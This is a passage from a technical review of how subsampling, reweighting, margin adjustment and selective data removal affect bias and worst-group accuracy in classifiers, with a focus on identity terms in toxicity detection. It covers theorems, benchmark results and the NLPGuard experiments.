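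The first theorem covers a dataset in which one class is rarer than the other. It assumes that the probability of each feature value changes smoothly, without sudden jumps, but assumes no particular shape such as a Gaussian. With n_min for the number of minority examples and C for a constant:

1/(600 × n_min^(1/3)) ≤ minimax excess risk ≤ C/n_min^(1/3)

The number of majority examples does not appear on either side. To halve the worst-case excess risk, a developer needs about eight times as many minority examples. Even with unlimited majority data, the developer would learn only how common each feature value is in the majority class. Determining which class is more likely at each value also requires knowing how common that value is in the minority class.

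The upper limit comes from a method that subsamples the majority to the size of the minority, n_min, divides the range of the feature into K equal bins, and gives each bin its more common label. Treating all examples in a bin alike blurs real differences and adds an error of about 1/K, which shrinks as the bins get narrower. Chance adds an error of about √(K/n_min), which grows as the bins get narrower because each holds fewer examples. The two errors are equal when K is about n_min^(1/3), and each is then about 1/n_min^(1/3).

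The theorem helps identify what kind of data reduces the error, but it is little help in estimating the size of the error in practice. With 100 minority examples, the lower limit is only 0.04 percentage points.

There are two exceptions. The first is a high overlap between groups, which Chatterji and colleagues analyse in a setting where the groups contain different texts but the same text would have the same label in either group. They measure overlap with a number τ between 0, when the groups share no feature values, and 1, when their distributions are identical. The lower limit on the excess risk then becomes:

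1/(200 × (n_min × (2 − τ) + n_maj × τ)^(1/3))

The expression multiplied by τ shows how much the majority examples can contribute. With 100 minority and 10,000 majority examples, the inner bracket equals 200 at zero overlap, 299 at an overlap of 0.01, and 1,190 at 0.1. At full overlap it reaches 10,100, the size of the whole dataset. Subsampling's guarantee does not improve with overlap, because it depends only on n_min.

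The second exception occurs when the difference between training and test data has a known structure. No general-purpose method can beat subsampling in the worst case, but a method that uses this structure may.

Both exceptions could apply to identity terms. Comments with and without the word "gay" have no overlap if the feature is the exact text, but they may overlap a great deal once the word is left out, because people use many of the same insults about everyone. A developer who knows that the term is irrelevant to the label also has structural knowledge, which both word removal and counterfactual augmentation use. These remedies could therefore do better than subsampling without contradicting the theorem.

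Chatterji and colleagues tested the main prediction on a training set of 2,500 cat photographs and 500 dog photographs. Adding only dogs raised accuracy on a balanced test by about 6 percentage points. Adding only cats had little effect and sometimes lowered accuracy. Adding both in the original five-to-one ratio gave accuracy less than 2 points higher than adding dogs alone. The pattern was similar for four training methods designed for unequal groups, but the experiment covered only one pair of small classes.

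### Why weights cannot always replace deletion

In a small model with plenty of data, reweighting can provide the benefit of balance without discarding examples. Giving each of 100 toxic comments a weight of 100, for instance, has about the same effect as deleting 9,900 of 10,000 harmless ones. This equivalence fails in a model large enough to fit every training example.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, explain the failure with the conditions that define the maximum-margin classifier. Among all sets of feature weights w that satisfy the following condition for every training example i, it has the smallest overall size:

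label_i × (w · features_i) ≥ 1

Here the label is 1 or −1. The condition does not include the importance a developer gives to each example, so changing that importance does not change the solution. Duplicating an example has no effect either, because the copy only repeats a condition. Deleting an example removes a condition, which can change the solution.

The loss function shows how the weights lose their effect during training. For an example that the model already classifies correctly, the logistic loss is roughly e^(−margin), where the margin measures how confidently correct the model is. A weight of 100 changes this to:

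100 × e^(−margin) = e^(−(margin − 4.6))

The weight therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by 4.6. When the data are separable, training can keep lowering the loss by making all margins larger, and a fixed difference of 4.6 eventually becomes negligible. In the rudeness example, let k be the classifier's coefficient on the score. If only the two closest examples matter, reweighting moves the boundary back by 4.6/(2k), which is 0.23 when k is 10 and 0.02 when k is 100.

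Sagawa and colleagues also describe how a large model can memorise minority examples using random details that occur nowhere else. Memorising requires larger weights, so training favours solutions that memorise fewer examples.

A hypothetical example shows how deleting data can change which feature a model relies on. Suppose the true signal gives the wrong label for 10% of examples, while the identity term gives the right label for all 10,000 majority examples and the wrong one for all 100 minority examples. A model that relies on the true signal has to memorise 1,010 examples, but one that relies on the identity term has to memorise only 100. After subsampling to 100 examples from each group, relying on the true signal requires memorising only 20 examples, while relying on the identity term still requires memorising 100. Reweighting doesn't change the original counts.

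The formal theorem requires more extreme conditions, including at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority example. Under these conditions, a sufficiently large linear model misclassifies at least two-thirds of the examples in the worst-performing group, with or without reweighting.

*Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) extends the result from linear models to large networks in which doubling every parameter multiplies the output by four, as in a simple two-layer network. Positive weights on the examples don't change the final maximum-margin problem, but they can affect the path of training and, if several solutions are equally good, which one the network reaches.

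Most developers stop training long before this limit, and then the weights can help. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples of each of two digits and 10 of each of two others. Without weights, the network separated the two common digits by step 40 but the two rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it learned all the distinctions at a similar pace, with balanced improvement by step 70. Their simplified mathematical model reaches the same end point with or without weights.

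Weights can also work when the model cannot fit all the data. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, analysed retraining only the last layer of a network and found that the usual weight, the ratio of the class sizes, is too small when the number of features is not negligible compared with the number of examples. If 20% of examples belong to the minority class and there is one feature for every five examples, their formula gives a weight of 7 instead of the usual 4.

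For two Gaussian classes whose centres are each two standard deviations from the midpoint, Stromberg and colleagues' equations then give a worst-class error of 5.5% with weights and 9.1% with subsampling. Subsampling does worse because it leaves only two examples per feature. The advantage of weights shrinks as the amount of data grows. If the minority class is too small for the number of features, the formula has no solution and no weight makes the two error rates equal.

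### Keeping the data and changing the margin

A developer with a very large model can also change the required margin, which example weights leave unchanged. Margin adjustment requires a larger margin for examples of the rarer class, which moves the boundary away from them. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (Mor and Carmon, 2025) derives formulas for the worst-class error with and without this adjustment, in a model with Gaussian classes and far more features than examples.

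For two classes with the same signal strength s, n minority examples and N majority examples, the formulas are:

ordinary training: Q(s√n / √(1 + N/n))

well-tuned margin adjustment: Q(s / √(1/n + 1/N))

Q(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian value exceeds t. With s = 0.2, the formulas give these errors:

| Minority and majority examples | Ordinary training | Margin adjustment |
|---|---|---|
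| 100 and 10,000 | 42% | 2.3% |
| 100 and 100 | 7.9% | 7.9% |

Under ordinary training, discarding 9,900 of the 10,000 majority examples cuts the error from 42% to 7.9%. Margin adjustment on the full data cuts it to 2.3%, and discarding examples would then increase it. Ordinary training on the full data has a high error because the sum of 10,000 majority examples contains much more random noise than the sum of 100 minority examples, and this noise dominates the classifier. The first formula fixes the classifier's constant term at zero. If the model also learns that term, its error on the smaller class approaches 100% as the number of features grows.

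These results fit the limit Chatterji and colleagues found. Even with unlimited majority examples, margin adjustment would only match a balanced set of 200 examples per class. Margin adjustment can use the majority data because the Gaussian model gives the data a known structure, but it can make up for missing minority examples only to a point. Mor and Carmon's results from fine-tuning a large image model only partly agreed with their theory.

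*A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) tests a related theory on text. Lyu and colleagues used BERT to convert 6,377 film reviews, only 2% of them negative, into 768 features each, and trained a maximum-margin classifier on them. In high dimensions, training pushes the scores of difficult examples to the edge of the margin, while the scores of similar new examples stay closer to the boundary or on the wrong side of it. This affected the rare class more, as the theory predicts. Lyu and colleagues also recommend adjusting the margins, which keeps every training example. The reviews were imbalanced by class, not by identity mention, so the experiment supports the explanation for text features but does not test it on identity terms.

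### Whether exact balance is the right target

Slightly unequal groups may do as well as the exactly equal ones that subsampling usually aims for. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the accuracy of the best linear classifier for 117,649 mixes of four groups in a Gaussian model. The balanced mix gave 92.1% on a balanced test, and a tenth of the mixes, including some far from balanced, gave at least 91.8%. The calculation depends only on proportions and ignores the extra error from having fewer examples, so it understates the benefit of stopping the removal of examples before the groups are equal.

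Balancing a training set on the wrong attribute can also reduce accuracy. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) describes a simulation with medical images in which one source hospital was a misleading cue, accounting for 90% of the minority class and 10% of the majority class. The simulation held the minority class at 100 images and varied the size of the majority. Equal classes gave the lowest average accuracy across the four combinations of class and hospital. A moderate surplus of majority images helped, but a 30-fold surplus lowered accuracy again. Equalising the classes left the link between hospital and label in place. A developer could make the same mistake with identity terms by equalising the numbers of toxic and harmless comments without regard to which ones mention a group.

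The surplus images helped the network learn more useful features. In *When resampling/reweighting improves feature learning in imbalanced classification?*, Obuchi and Tanaka (2024) likewise found a case in a simplified model where leaving the data unbalanced gives the best features, whatever the loss function. Their derivation uses a method from physics that is not mathematically rigorous. Together, these results favour learning features from all the data and balancing only the last layer, as Chaudhuri and colleagues did with their images.

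Chou and Hoang (2026) report a more extreme counterexample in *When Data Imbalance Helps*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind BERT, to predict whether the sum of five integers was odd or even. The models could also use a simpler but unreliable clue, which was whether the largest integer was odd or even. None of 30 two-layer models with two attention heads learned the true rule when the clue was right half the time, and so carried no information, but 23 of 30 did when it was right 90% of the time. For the smallest one-layer model, the same change reduced the number that learned the rule from 10 to 0.

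Chou and Hoang suggest that the larger models quickly fit the examples that follow the clue, after which the exceptions dominate the training signal. Their measurements are consistent with this explanation but do not establish the cause. All the training sets had 16,384 examples, so the experiment tests the effect of balance, not the amount of data. It shows that balance does not always help, but the task is so artificial that the result gives little guidance about toxic comments.

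### What happens when no examples of a group remain

All the theorems in favour of subsampling assume that the minority's examples are kept. Chatterji and colleagues define subsampling as taking every minority example and an equal number of majority examples. Deleting every comment that mentions a group leaves no examples from that group. As the number of minority examples, n_min, approaches zero, the upper limit C/n_min^(1/3) grows without bound and so guarantees nothing. If the groups also have no overlap, the remaining comments provide almost no information about how to label comments that mention the deleted group.

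Deleting only the toxic comments that mention identity terms instead reverses the false rule, as the Civil Comments counts showed. The same effect occurs in Chaudhuri and colleagues' model, where the best classifier for the remaining data uses the false rule if the groups that contradict it are absent.

Their Gaussian model also predicts the effect of total removal under favourable assumptions. With 10,000 examples in each majority group and 100 in each minority group, deleting both groups with a mention leaves 100 toxic and 10,000 harmless comments. The boundary no longer tilts towards the mention, but it again shifts by about 0.6 towards the toxic class, so the classifier misses more abuse of every kind. The tilt disappears only because the model assumes that toxic and harmless comments differ in the same way whether or not they mention the group. If abuse of a group takes forms that rarely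 occur elsewhere, the classifier cannot learn to recognise them from the remaining comments.

The amount of data left is therefore a poor guide to whether the theory applies. Deleting all comments that mention an identity from the labelled Civil Comments data leaves more than three times as many examples as cutting the four cells to equal size, but the argument for balancing applies only to the smaller set, in which half of the comments mention an identity.

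## Benchmark tests of balancing groups and of removing selected examples

The theorems on undersampling assume idealised data. To test whether balancing also works on real images and text, researchers mostly use four public benchmarks: Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In each one, the training labels correlate with an attribute that should not determine them.

### Four benchmarks and their groups

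Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of each kind appear on the matching background. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and the attribute is gender. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to classify whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The attribute is whether the second sentence contains "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing", which are more common in contradictions. In CivilComments, the narrower version of the comment data, the attribute is whether a comment mentions any of eight identities.

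Each combination of label and attribute is a group, so MultiNLI has six groups and the other benchmarks have four each. The table below uses group counts from Idrissi and colleagues. Their table appears to swap the two kinds of bird. The odds ratio is the factor by which the attribute multiplies the odds of a label, so a ratio of 1 means no link between the attribute and the label.

| Benchmark | Training examples | Smallest group | Left after subsampling | Odds ratio |
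|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land | 224 (5%) | 359 |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men | 5,548 (3%) | 15 |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 pairs with a negation word where the second sentence follows | 9,126 (4%) | 7.4 |
| CivilComments | 269,038 | 12,731 toxic comments with no identity mention | 50,924 (19%) | 2.3 |

In CivilComments, subsampling deletes comments based partly on whether they mention an identity. It keeps all toxic comments that mention no identity, because they are the smallest group, and deletes 28% of toxic comments that mention an identity, 86% of harmless comments that mention one, and 91% of harmless comments that mention none. This raises the share of training comments that mention an identity from 40% to 50%, whereas sentence removal would cut it to zero. A good result for subsampling on this benchmark is therefore not evidence for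 deleting every mention.

### Subsampling in large image networks

Sagawa and colleagues trained networks of increasing size on CelebA, first using all the images and reweighting them so that each group counted equally. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the images in its worst group. Networks large enough to fit every training image misclassified more than 60% of their worst group, even though their average error was lower.

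Subsampling reversed the effect of network size, so that larger networks trained on only 3.4% of the images made fewer errors both on average and in the worst group. A large network trained on this subset had an average error of 11.1% and a worst-group error of 15.1%. The small reweighted network had almost the same average error, 11.3%, but its worst-group error was 10.5 percentage points higher.

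That comparison changes both network size and training data, so it does not isolate the effect of deletion. Among large networks, subsampling cut the worst-group error from over 60% to 15.1%. On Waterbirds, subsampling kept 4.6% of the images, and large models trained on them again matched or beat the best model that used all the data.

These 2020 experiments used networks that are small by today's standards. The larger reweighted networks trained until they fitted every training image, at which point reweighting loses its effect.

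### Seven training methods compared

Idrissi and colleagues compared seven methods, using BERT for text and ResNet-50, a standard image network, for photographs. They tried 50 combinations of training settings for each method and dataset and repeated each one five times.

Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one model briefly, then trains a second that gives more weight to the examples the first model got wrong. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) continually shifts weight during training towards the groups with the highest loss. The other methods are ordinary training and four forms of balancing, which either reweight or subsample the data to equalise the classes or the groups.

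The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across runs for CivilComments.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 ± 2.0 |
| JTT | 85.6 | 75.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 ± 1.6 |
| Class reweighting | 86.1 | 82.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 ± 0.6 |
| Class subsampling | 82.4 | 79.9 | 64.9 | 51.2 ± 3.0 |
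| Group reweighting | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 ± 1.9 |
| Group subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 ± 1.4 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 ± 1.2 |

On CivilComments, group subsampling raised worst-group accuracy by 10.5 points over ordinary training. Group reweighting did equally well without deleting any comments, but subsampling was faster. Across the four datasets, a pass through the subsampled data took about 5 minutes, compared with 33 for group reweighting. Subsampling also depended less on careful tuning. When Idrissi and colleagues ruled out early stopping and strong penalties on large weights, subsampling lost 1.5 points on average, while group reweighting lost 12.

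The two methods are also more alike than they seem, because a reweighted model that stops early has trained on the rare examples many times but on only some of the common ones. On CelebA, the best group-reweighted model stopped so early that it had trained on an estimated 44% of the majority images.

Much of the gain on CivilComments did not require information about identities. Class reweighting, which makes toxic comments count as much as harmless ones regardless of whom they mention, accounted for 6.2 of the 10.5 points gained in worst-group accuracy.

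Class subsampling, by contrast, scored 10 points below ordinary training. It deletes harmless comments at random until the two classes are equal, which leaves 61,030 comments. This raises the ratio of toxic to harmless comments by the same factor among comments with and without an identity mention, so the odds ratio stays at 2.3. Idrissi and colleagues suggest class subsampling may delete too many examples from the worst group when that group is small. This explanation fits CivilComments poorly, because the harmless comments form its two largest groups.

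Two comparisons help narrow down the cause. Class reweighting has the same balance of classes but uses all the comments, and it scored 16 points higher. Group subsampling uses slightly fewer comments but breaks the link between identity and toxicity, and it scored 21 points higher. In this experiment, losing four-fifths of the data did serious damage only when that link remained in the rest.

MultiNLI is the benchmark closest to filtering with a short list of identity terms, since its attribute is whether one of four listed words is present. Group subsampling gained only 1.3 points there, about the size of the variation between runs, while group DRO gained 10.4. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) later reported a gain of 0.6 points from subsampling on the same benchmark.

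Idrissi and colleagues propose that negation words are too rare to dominate training. Only 7% of the pairs contain one, so the classifier has to learn other features anyway, and subsampling removes 96% of the examples it could learn them from. Individual identity terms are often even rarer. "Gay" appears in fewer than 1% of the Wikipedia comments, so cutting all groups to the size of the smallest would probably be a poor way to correct bias involving that one word.

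### Average accuracy and the kind of error

Idrissi and colleagues did not report average accuracy, so their results do not show how much accuracy the balanced classifiers lost on the other groups. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) reports both average and worst-group accuracy for several other methods. Its own method finds likely groups by clustering examples, transforms the features, and trains a new classifier on data balanced across those groups. Each cell below gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in percent.

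| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.3 / 72.6 | 95.6 / 47.2 | 82.1 / 68.1 | 92.3 / 57.1 |
| JTT | 93.3 / 86.7 | 88.0 / 81.1 | 78.6 / 72.6 | 91.1 / 69.3 |
| *Let Samples Speak* | 95.7 / 91.1 | 88.7 / 84.3 | 80.4 / 73.1 | 87.2 / 79.5 |

Both methods lowered average accuracy on every benchmark. On CivilComments, the clustering method raised accuracy in the worst group by 22 points and lowered average accuracy by 5. Because the method combines balancing with other changes, this result does not isolate the effect of balancing on average accuracy.

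On CivilComments, the low worst-group accuracy of ordinary training (57.1%) appears to come from missing toxic comments, not from flagging harmless comments that mention an identity. Those harmless comments make up 34% of the training set. If the test set has a similar mix and the classifier got only 57.1% of them right, its average accuracy could be at most about 86%, but the reported average is 92.3%. The worst of the four groups used here must therefore be one of the two toxic ones.

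This reasoning does not hold for tests that score each identity separately, because harmless comments about a single identity make up a much smaller share of the data. Papers differ in which groups they use. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), for example, uses the four broad groups for both training and testing.

The original problem was false flags on harmless comments. Balancing the groups tends to make a classifier flag more comments of every kind, which can raise worst-group accuracy by catching more abuse without reducing false flags on harmless comments about gay people. A developer who wants to reduce false flags therefore has to measure them directly.

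### Group labels for choosing the model

A developer who trains many versions of a classifier has to pick one, usually by testing them on a validation set, which is a set of labelled examples held back from training. Idrissi and colleagues picked the version with the highest worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels in the validation set. They then repeated the selection using average accuracy, which does not. Averaged over the four benchmarks, worst-group accuracy was:

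| Training method | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no group labels | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Group subsampling | 78.8% | 68.4% |

Ordinary training with group labels used only to choose the model gave an accuracy of 73.5%, while using the labels only for subsampling gave 68.4%. Idrissi and colleagues therefore concluded that group labels matter most for model selection.

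Selecting models by average accuracy can favour one that relies on the false rule, because average accuracy depends mainly on the largest groups, where the rule usually gives the right answer. When training stops also matters, because worst-group accuracy under the reweighting methods often peaked early and then declined.

Model selection may also explain why papers disagree widely about ordinary training on CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 79.7%, while *Let Samples Speak* reports 47.2% and Jain and colleagues report 45.9%. An apparent gain from balancing can therefore depend heavily on how well the researchers tuned the baseline.

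The developer of a toxicity classifier can have human raters record identity mentions in a validation set much smaller than the training set. This modest labelling effort is worthwhile even if the developer deletes no training sentences.

### Balancing on the wrong attribute

Even with good labels, a developer has to decide which groups to balance. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, tested this choice with 8,900 comments from Civil Comments and three image datasets. They selected the comments so that a mention of gender predicted toxicity in 87.5% of cases. When the comments were divided by whether they mentioned religion, the pattern held for 95% of one group and 80% of the other. In the test set, neither a mention of gender nor a mention of religion predicted toxicity.

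BERT's accuracy fell from 88.6% on validation comments with the same pattern to 72.6% on the test set. On the validation comments, accuracy differed by 9.5 points between the religion groups but by only 1.6 between the gender groups. A developer looking at these figures would probably balance the data by religion, although the false rule was about gender.

Alloula and colleagues then retrained the model with resampling, which draws each small batch of training examples equally from the chosen groups without deleting any examples. The table shows accuracy, averaged over three runs, on the religion group where the model did worse.

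| Groups balanced | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.6% |
| Gender mention and toxicity | 77.3% |
| Religion mention | 68.5% |

Balancing gender mentions against toxicity helped the worse-performing religion group, but balancing by religion did not, because the two religion groups were already equal in size and equally toxic. Drawing evenly from them left the link between gender and toxicity intact. The 4-point drop is uncertain because results for the religion grouping varied by 4.9 points between runs. But across all four datasets and four methods, grouping by the second attribute, such as religion, reduced performance in 10 of 16 experiments.

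Errors in the labels did less harm than using the wrong attribute. Resampling still achieved 76.7% on the comments when 25% of the labels for gender and toxicity groups were corrupted. It fell to 72.4%, no better than ordinary training, when half were corrupted. This suggests that balancing can still help when a word list is moderately inaccurate, although random errors may do less harm than the systematic errors that come from word lists.

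The false rule in this experiment was much stronger than the one in the original comments. It held 87.5% of the time, which changes the odds of toxicity 49-fold, compared with 2.3-fold in the CivilComments benchmark. The result shows how a poor grouping can fail, but the gains and losses would probably be smaller on ordinary data.

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, a second paper from the same team, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested how much a group's share of the data matters by varying it from 0% to 100% in eleven steps while keeping the size of the fine-tuning set fixed. They used chest X-rays, skin images, coloured digits and Civil Comments. For some groups, accuracy was the same whether the fine-tuning data contained only that group or none of it, but for others it changed considerably. For example, a model for skin images was almost 10% less accurate on images from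 one source when it had trained on none from that source.

Their explanation is that a group's share of the training data matters when the pretrained model represents that group's examples differently from those of other groups. They proved a limited version for classifiers where only the last layer changes. In these classifiers, if the network represents the two groups almost identically within each class, changing the groups' shares cannot change the accuracy on either group much.

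This finding gives only limited support to sentence removal. It suggests that a classifier can sometimes do without examples of a group, but each model had trained on a random sample of the original data before the fine-tuning in which the group's share fell to zero. The experiment also varied how often a group appeared, not how often its examples were toxic, so it does not test whether deletion removes a false association between the group and toxicity.

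### What carries over from images to text

The image benchmarks provide good evidence that a large network can rely on an irrelevant attribute and memorise the exceptions, and that deleting majority examples can discourage this. The mechanism does not depend on whether the input is an image or text, and the results on CivilComments are consistent with it.

The size of the benefit on one dataset is not a reliable guide to its size on another. In Idrissi and colleagues' tests, subsampling gained 3.6 points on Waterbirds and 10.5 on CivilComments, even though the background in Waterbirds predicts the label far more strongly than an identity mention predicts toxicity. The tests cover only four benchmarks, which differ in size, class balance and task, so we can't reliably predict the gain from how strongly such a feature predicts the label.

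Image benchmarks also do not test the hardest part of the language problem, which is learning which uses of an identity term are harmful. A lake behind a bird never changes what kind of bird it is, so a classifier can safely ignore the background, whereas an identity term can be part of what makes a comment abusive.

Recent work has changed the methods more than the datasets and models used to test them. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) still uses Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, and *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) still fine-tunes ResNet-50 and BERT. Current language models are much larger and are pretrained on far more text about every group. These differences could make them less dependent on the balance of a small training set, or could leave them with associations that balancing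 cannot remove. Tests on BERT cannot show which effect occurs.

### Removing examples by their estimated effect

Subsampling deletes majority examples at random, although some do more harm than others. Jain and colleagues' D3M method estimates the effect of each training example and deletes those that worsen predictions for the worst-performing groups. It needs group labels for the validation set but not for the training set.

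The method first estimates how each training example changes the classifier's confidence in the right answer for each validation example. These estimates come from 100 models, each trained on a random half of the data. D3M then averages the effects within each validation group and combines the averages into one score for training example i:

score_i = sum over groups g of [e^(loss_g) × effect of i on g] / sum over groups g of e^(loss_g)

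Here loss_g is the original classifier's average loss on group g, so groups with higher losses get more weight. Suppose two groups have losses of 1.5 and 0.5. Their weights are then 0.73 and 0.27. An example with an effect of −0.2 on the first group and +0.3 on the second gets a score of about −0.07. D3M deletes it, even though its unweighted average effect is positive.

Jain and colleagues tested D3M on a version of CelebA where the task is to classify people as young or old. They selected 40,000 images of young women and old men, and 10,000 of old women and young men. Balancing the groups exactly would require deleting 30,000 images, whereas D3M needed to delete only about 10,000. Worst-group accuracy was 56.7% with ordinary training, 68.5% with group subsampling and 75.6% with D3M. Group reweighting also achieved 75.6%, without deleting any images.

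They then looked for what the harmful images had in common. Five combinations of label and appearance had the most negative average scores: young people with gray or blond hair, and old people with stubble, bushy eyebrows or sideburns. Deleting every image in these five categories raised worst-group accuracy by nearly 12 points to 68.4%, which was 7 points lower than D3M achieved by selecting images individually.

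Deleting whole categories resembles deleting every toxic comment that contains a listed word. Both methods are easy to explain and check, but they discard useful examples along with harmful ones, which may be why the category rule did worse. Many images in the worst categories also had wrong labels, such as platinum blond hair recorded as gray, so some of the improvement may have come from removing errors. A developer could correct such labels instead of deleting the images.

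MultiNLI was the only text dataset in these tests. D3M raised worst-group accuracy on it from 67.2% to 76.0%, while subsampling reached 67.8%. This suggests that choosing carefully which examples to remove can work when random deletion discards too much data. Jain and colleagues did not test toxic comments. There, the same approach could in principle keep the informative mentions of a group and delete only those that teach the false rule.

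### Removing examples by difficulty

Other methods select examples by how easily a model learns them, on the theory that very easy examples often contain a shortcut. Zhou, Sap and colleagues tested this approach in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), using about 86,000 tweets, of which 32,000 were toxic. They kept a third of the training data, with the same proportions of toxic and harmless tweets, and used it to fine-tune RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT.

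One filter, AFLite, repeatedly trains simple classifiers and discards the tweets that most of them label correctly. Another, DataMaps, tracks a model's confidence in each tweet's correct label during training and sorts the tweets into easy (confidence is high), hard (confidence stays low) and ambiguous (confidence fluctuates). Zhou and colleagues also trained on a random third of the tweets, which shows how much of any change comes from having less data.

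The table gives overall accuracy and the false positive rate on tweets that mention a minority identity in inoffensive terms. The last column shows the correlation between such mentions and the toxic label in the training data, where 0 means no linear relationship.

| Training data | Accuracy | False positive rate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 94.2% | 10.2% | 0.045 |
| Random third | 94.1% | 9.3% | 0.035 |
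| AFLite | 93.9% | 11.3% | 0.043 |
| DataMaps, ambiguous | 94.3% | 7.4% | 0.013 |
| DataMaps, hard | 94.5% | 6.3% | 0.008 |
| DataMaps, easy | 94.0% | 5.9% | 0.077 |

Randomly removing two-thirds of the tweets barely changed accuracy, so this dataset had many more examples than the classifier needed. Training on the hard tweets cut the false positive rate by 4 points and slightly raised accuracy. But the test set has only 602 tweets with identity mentions, so the improvement is at most 24 tweets. The original correlation was also weak, so there was little false association with identities to remove.

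Surprisingly, the model trained on the easy tweets had the lowest false positive rate, even though those tweets had the strongest correlation between identity mentions and toxicity. It also missed more toxic tweets that mention minorities, which partly explains why it flagged fewer harmless ones. A developer's ranking of the easy set would have depended on whether they checked only the correlation in the filtered data or only the false positive rate.

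The improvements did not reliably extend to disparities by the race of the person tweeting. Zhou and colleagues ran the classifiers on 12,000 tweets by users who had reported their race. The original classifier flagged 12.6% of tweets by African American users and 7.2% of tweets by white users, a gap of 5.4 points. Training on the hard tweets reduced the gap only to 5.3 points. AFLite, which had not helped with identity mentions, reduced it to 4.3.

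Changing labels worked better than deleting tweets. Zhou and colleagues used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite toxic-labelled tweets in African American English as white-aligned English. When a classifier judged the rewrite harmless, they relabelled the original tweet as harmless, changing 954 labels in total. The racial gap fell to 3.7 points. They agreed with 84% of the new labels in a sample of 50, but warned against using the method in practice, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen little African American English.

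These experiments cover one dataset and one model, but more recent work found the same weakness in selecting examples by difficulty. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested five ways of scoring examples and five selection rules on ten benchmarks, including CivilComments and MultiNLI. Choosing difficult examples sometimes weakened the link between attribute and label in the selected data, but did not reliably improve the classifier on the group where it performed worst.

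They also found that average accuracy can hide the damage from deletion. As they trained classifiers on ever smaller random subsets of Waterbirds, average accuracy stayed high while worst-group accuracy fell substantially. Among classifiers trained on 10% of the images, those with similar average accuracy differed widely in worst-group accuracy.

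## Retraining after sentence removal: the NLPGuard experiments

The benchmark experiments reduced the size of large groups or deleted individually selected examples. In the NLPGuard experiments, Greco and colleagues instead deleted every training comment that contained a listed word, retrained the classifier, and counted how many identity terms still influenced it.

The NLPGuard experiments began with Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier built on BERT, which other developers had trained on Wikipedia comments. It gave the harmless text "I like this city! There are many black people!" a 0.53 probability of being toxic. A sentence praising a modern city where nobody judges gay people scored 0.88.

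### How NLPGuard finds the words

The method analyses a collection of texts, which can be unlabelled. For the main experiment, Greco and colleagues used 153,164 Wikipedia comments from the test set, of which Detoxify flagged 36,148 as toxic.

A technique called Integrated Gradients then divides the score of each flagged comment among its words. It starts from a blank version of the comment, changes it gradually into the real one, and tracks how strongly the score responds to each word along the way. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, and each number x_i receives a contribution:

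contribution of x_i = (x_i − blank value) × average slope of the score with respect to x_i along the path

A word's contribution is the sum over its numbers, and the contributions of all the words add up to the difference between the comment's score and the score of a blank comment. If a blank comment scored 0.01, the contributions of the words in the sentence about black people would add up to 0.52.

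To rank words across all the flagged comments, NLPGuard averages:

word score = sum of the word's contributions / number of times the word occurs

Averaging a word's contribution over its occurrences lets rare words rank highly. A word that occurs 200 times with a total contribution of 40 scores 0.20, while one that occurs twice with a total of 0.6 scores 0.30. Greco and colleagues kept the 400 highest-scoring words, about a tenth of the total.

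The NLPGuard experiments also included SHAP, which estimates each word's influence by hiding different combinations of words. SHAP took about 30 seconds per comment, compared with 0.2 seconds for Integrated Gradients, and the two techniques agreed on 307 of the 400 words.

Next, the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo received definitions of the nine characteristics that Britain's Equality Act 2010 protects, including race, sex, religion and disability. It classified each of the 400 words without a sentence for context. It assigned 93 of them (23%) to a protected characteristic, and this number is Detoxify's reliance count.

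Of the same 400 words, two experts from the research team marked 72 and 66, crowd workers marked 108, and the 51-term list from Dixon and colleagues would have caught only 9. Greco and colleagues chose the language model because it agreed with the experts more closely than the crowd workers did. Its Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.67 with one expert and 0.56 with the other. Combined with the counts, these values imply that each expert left between 32 and 42 of the model's 93 words unmarked.

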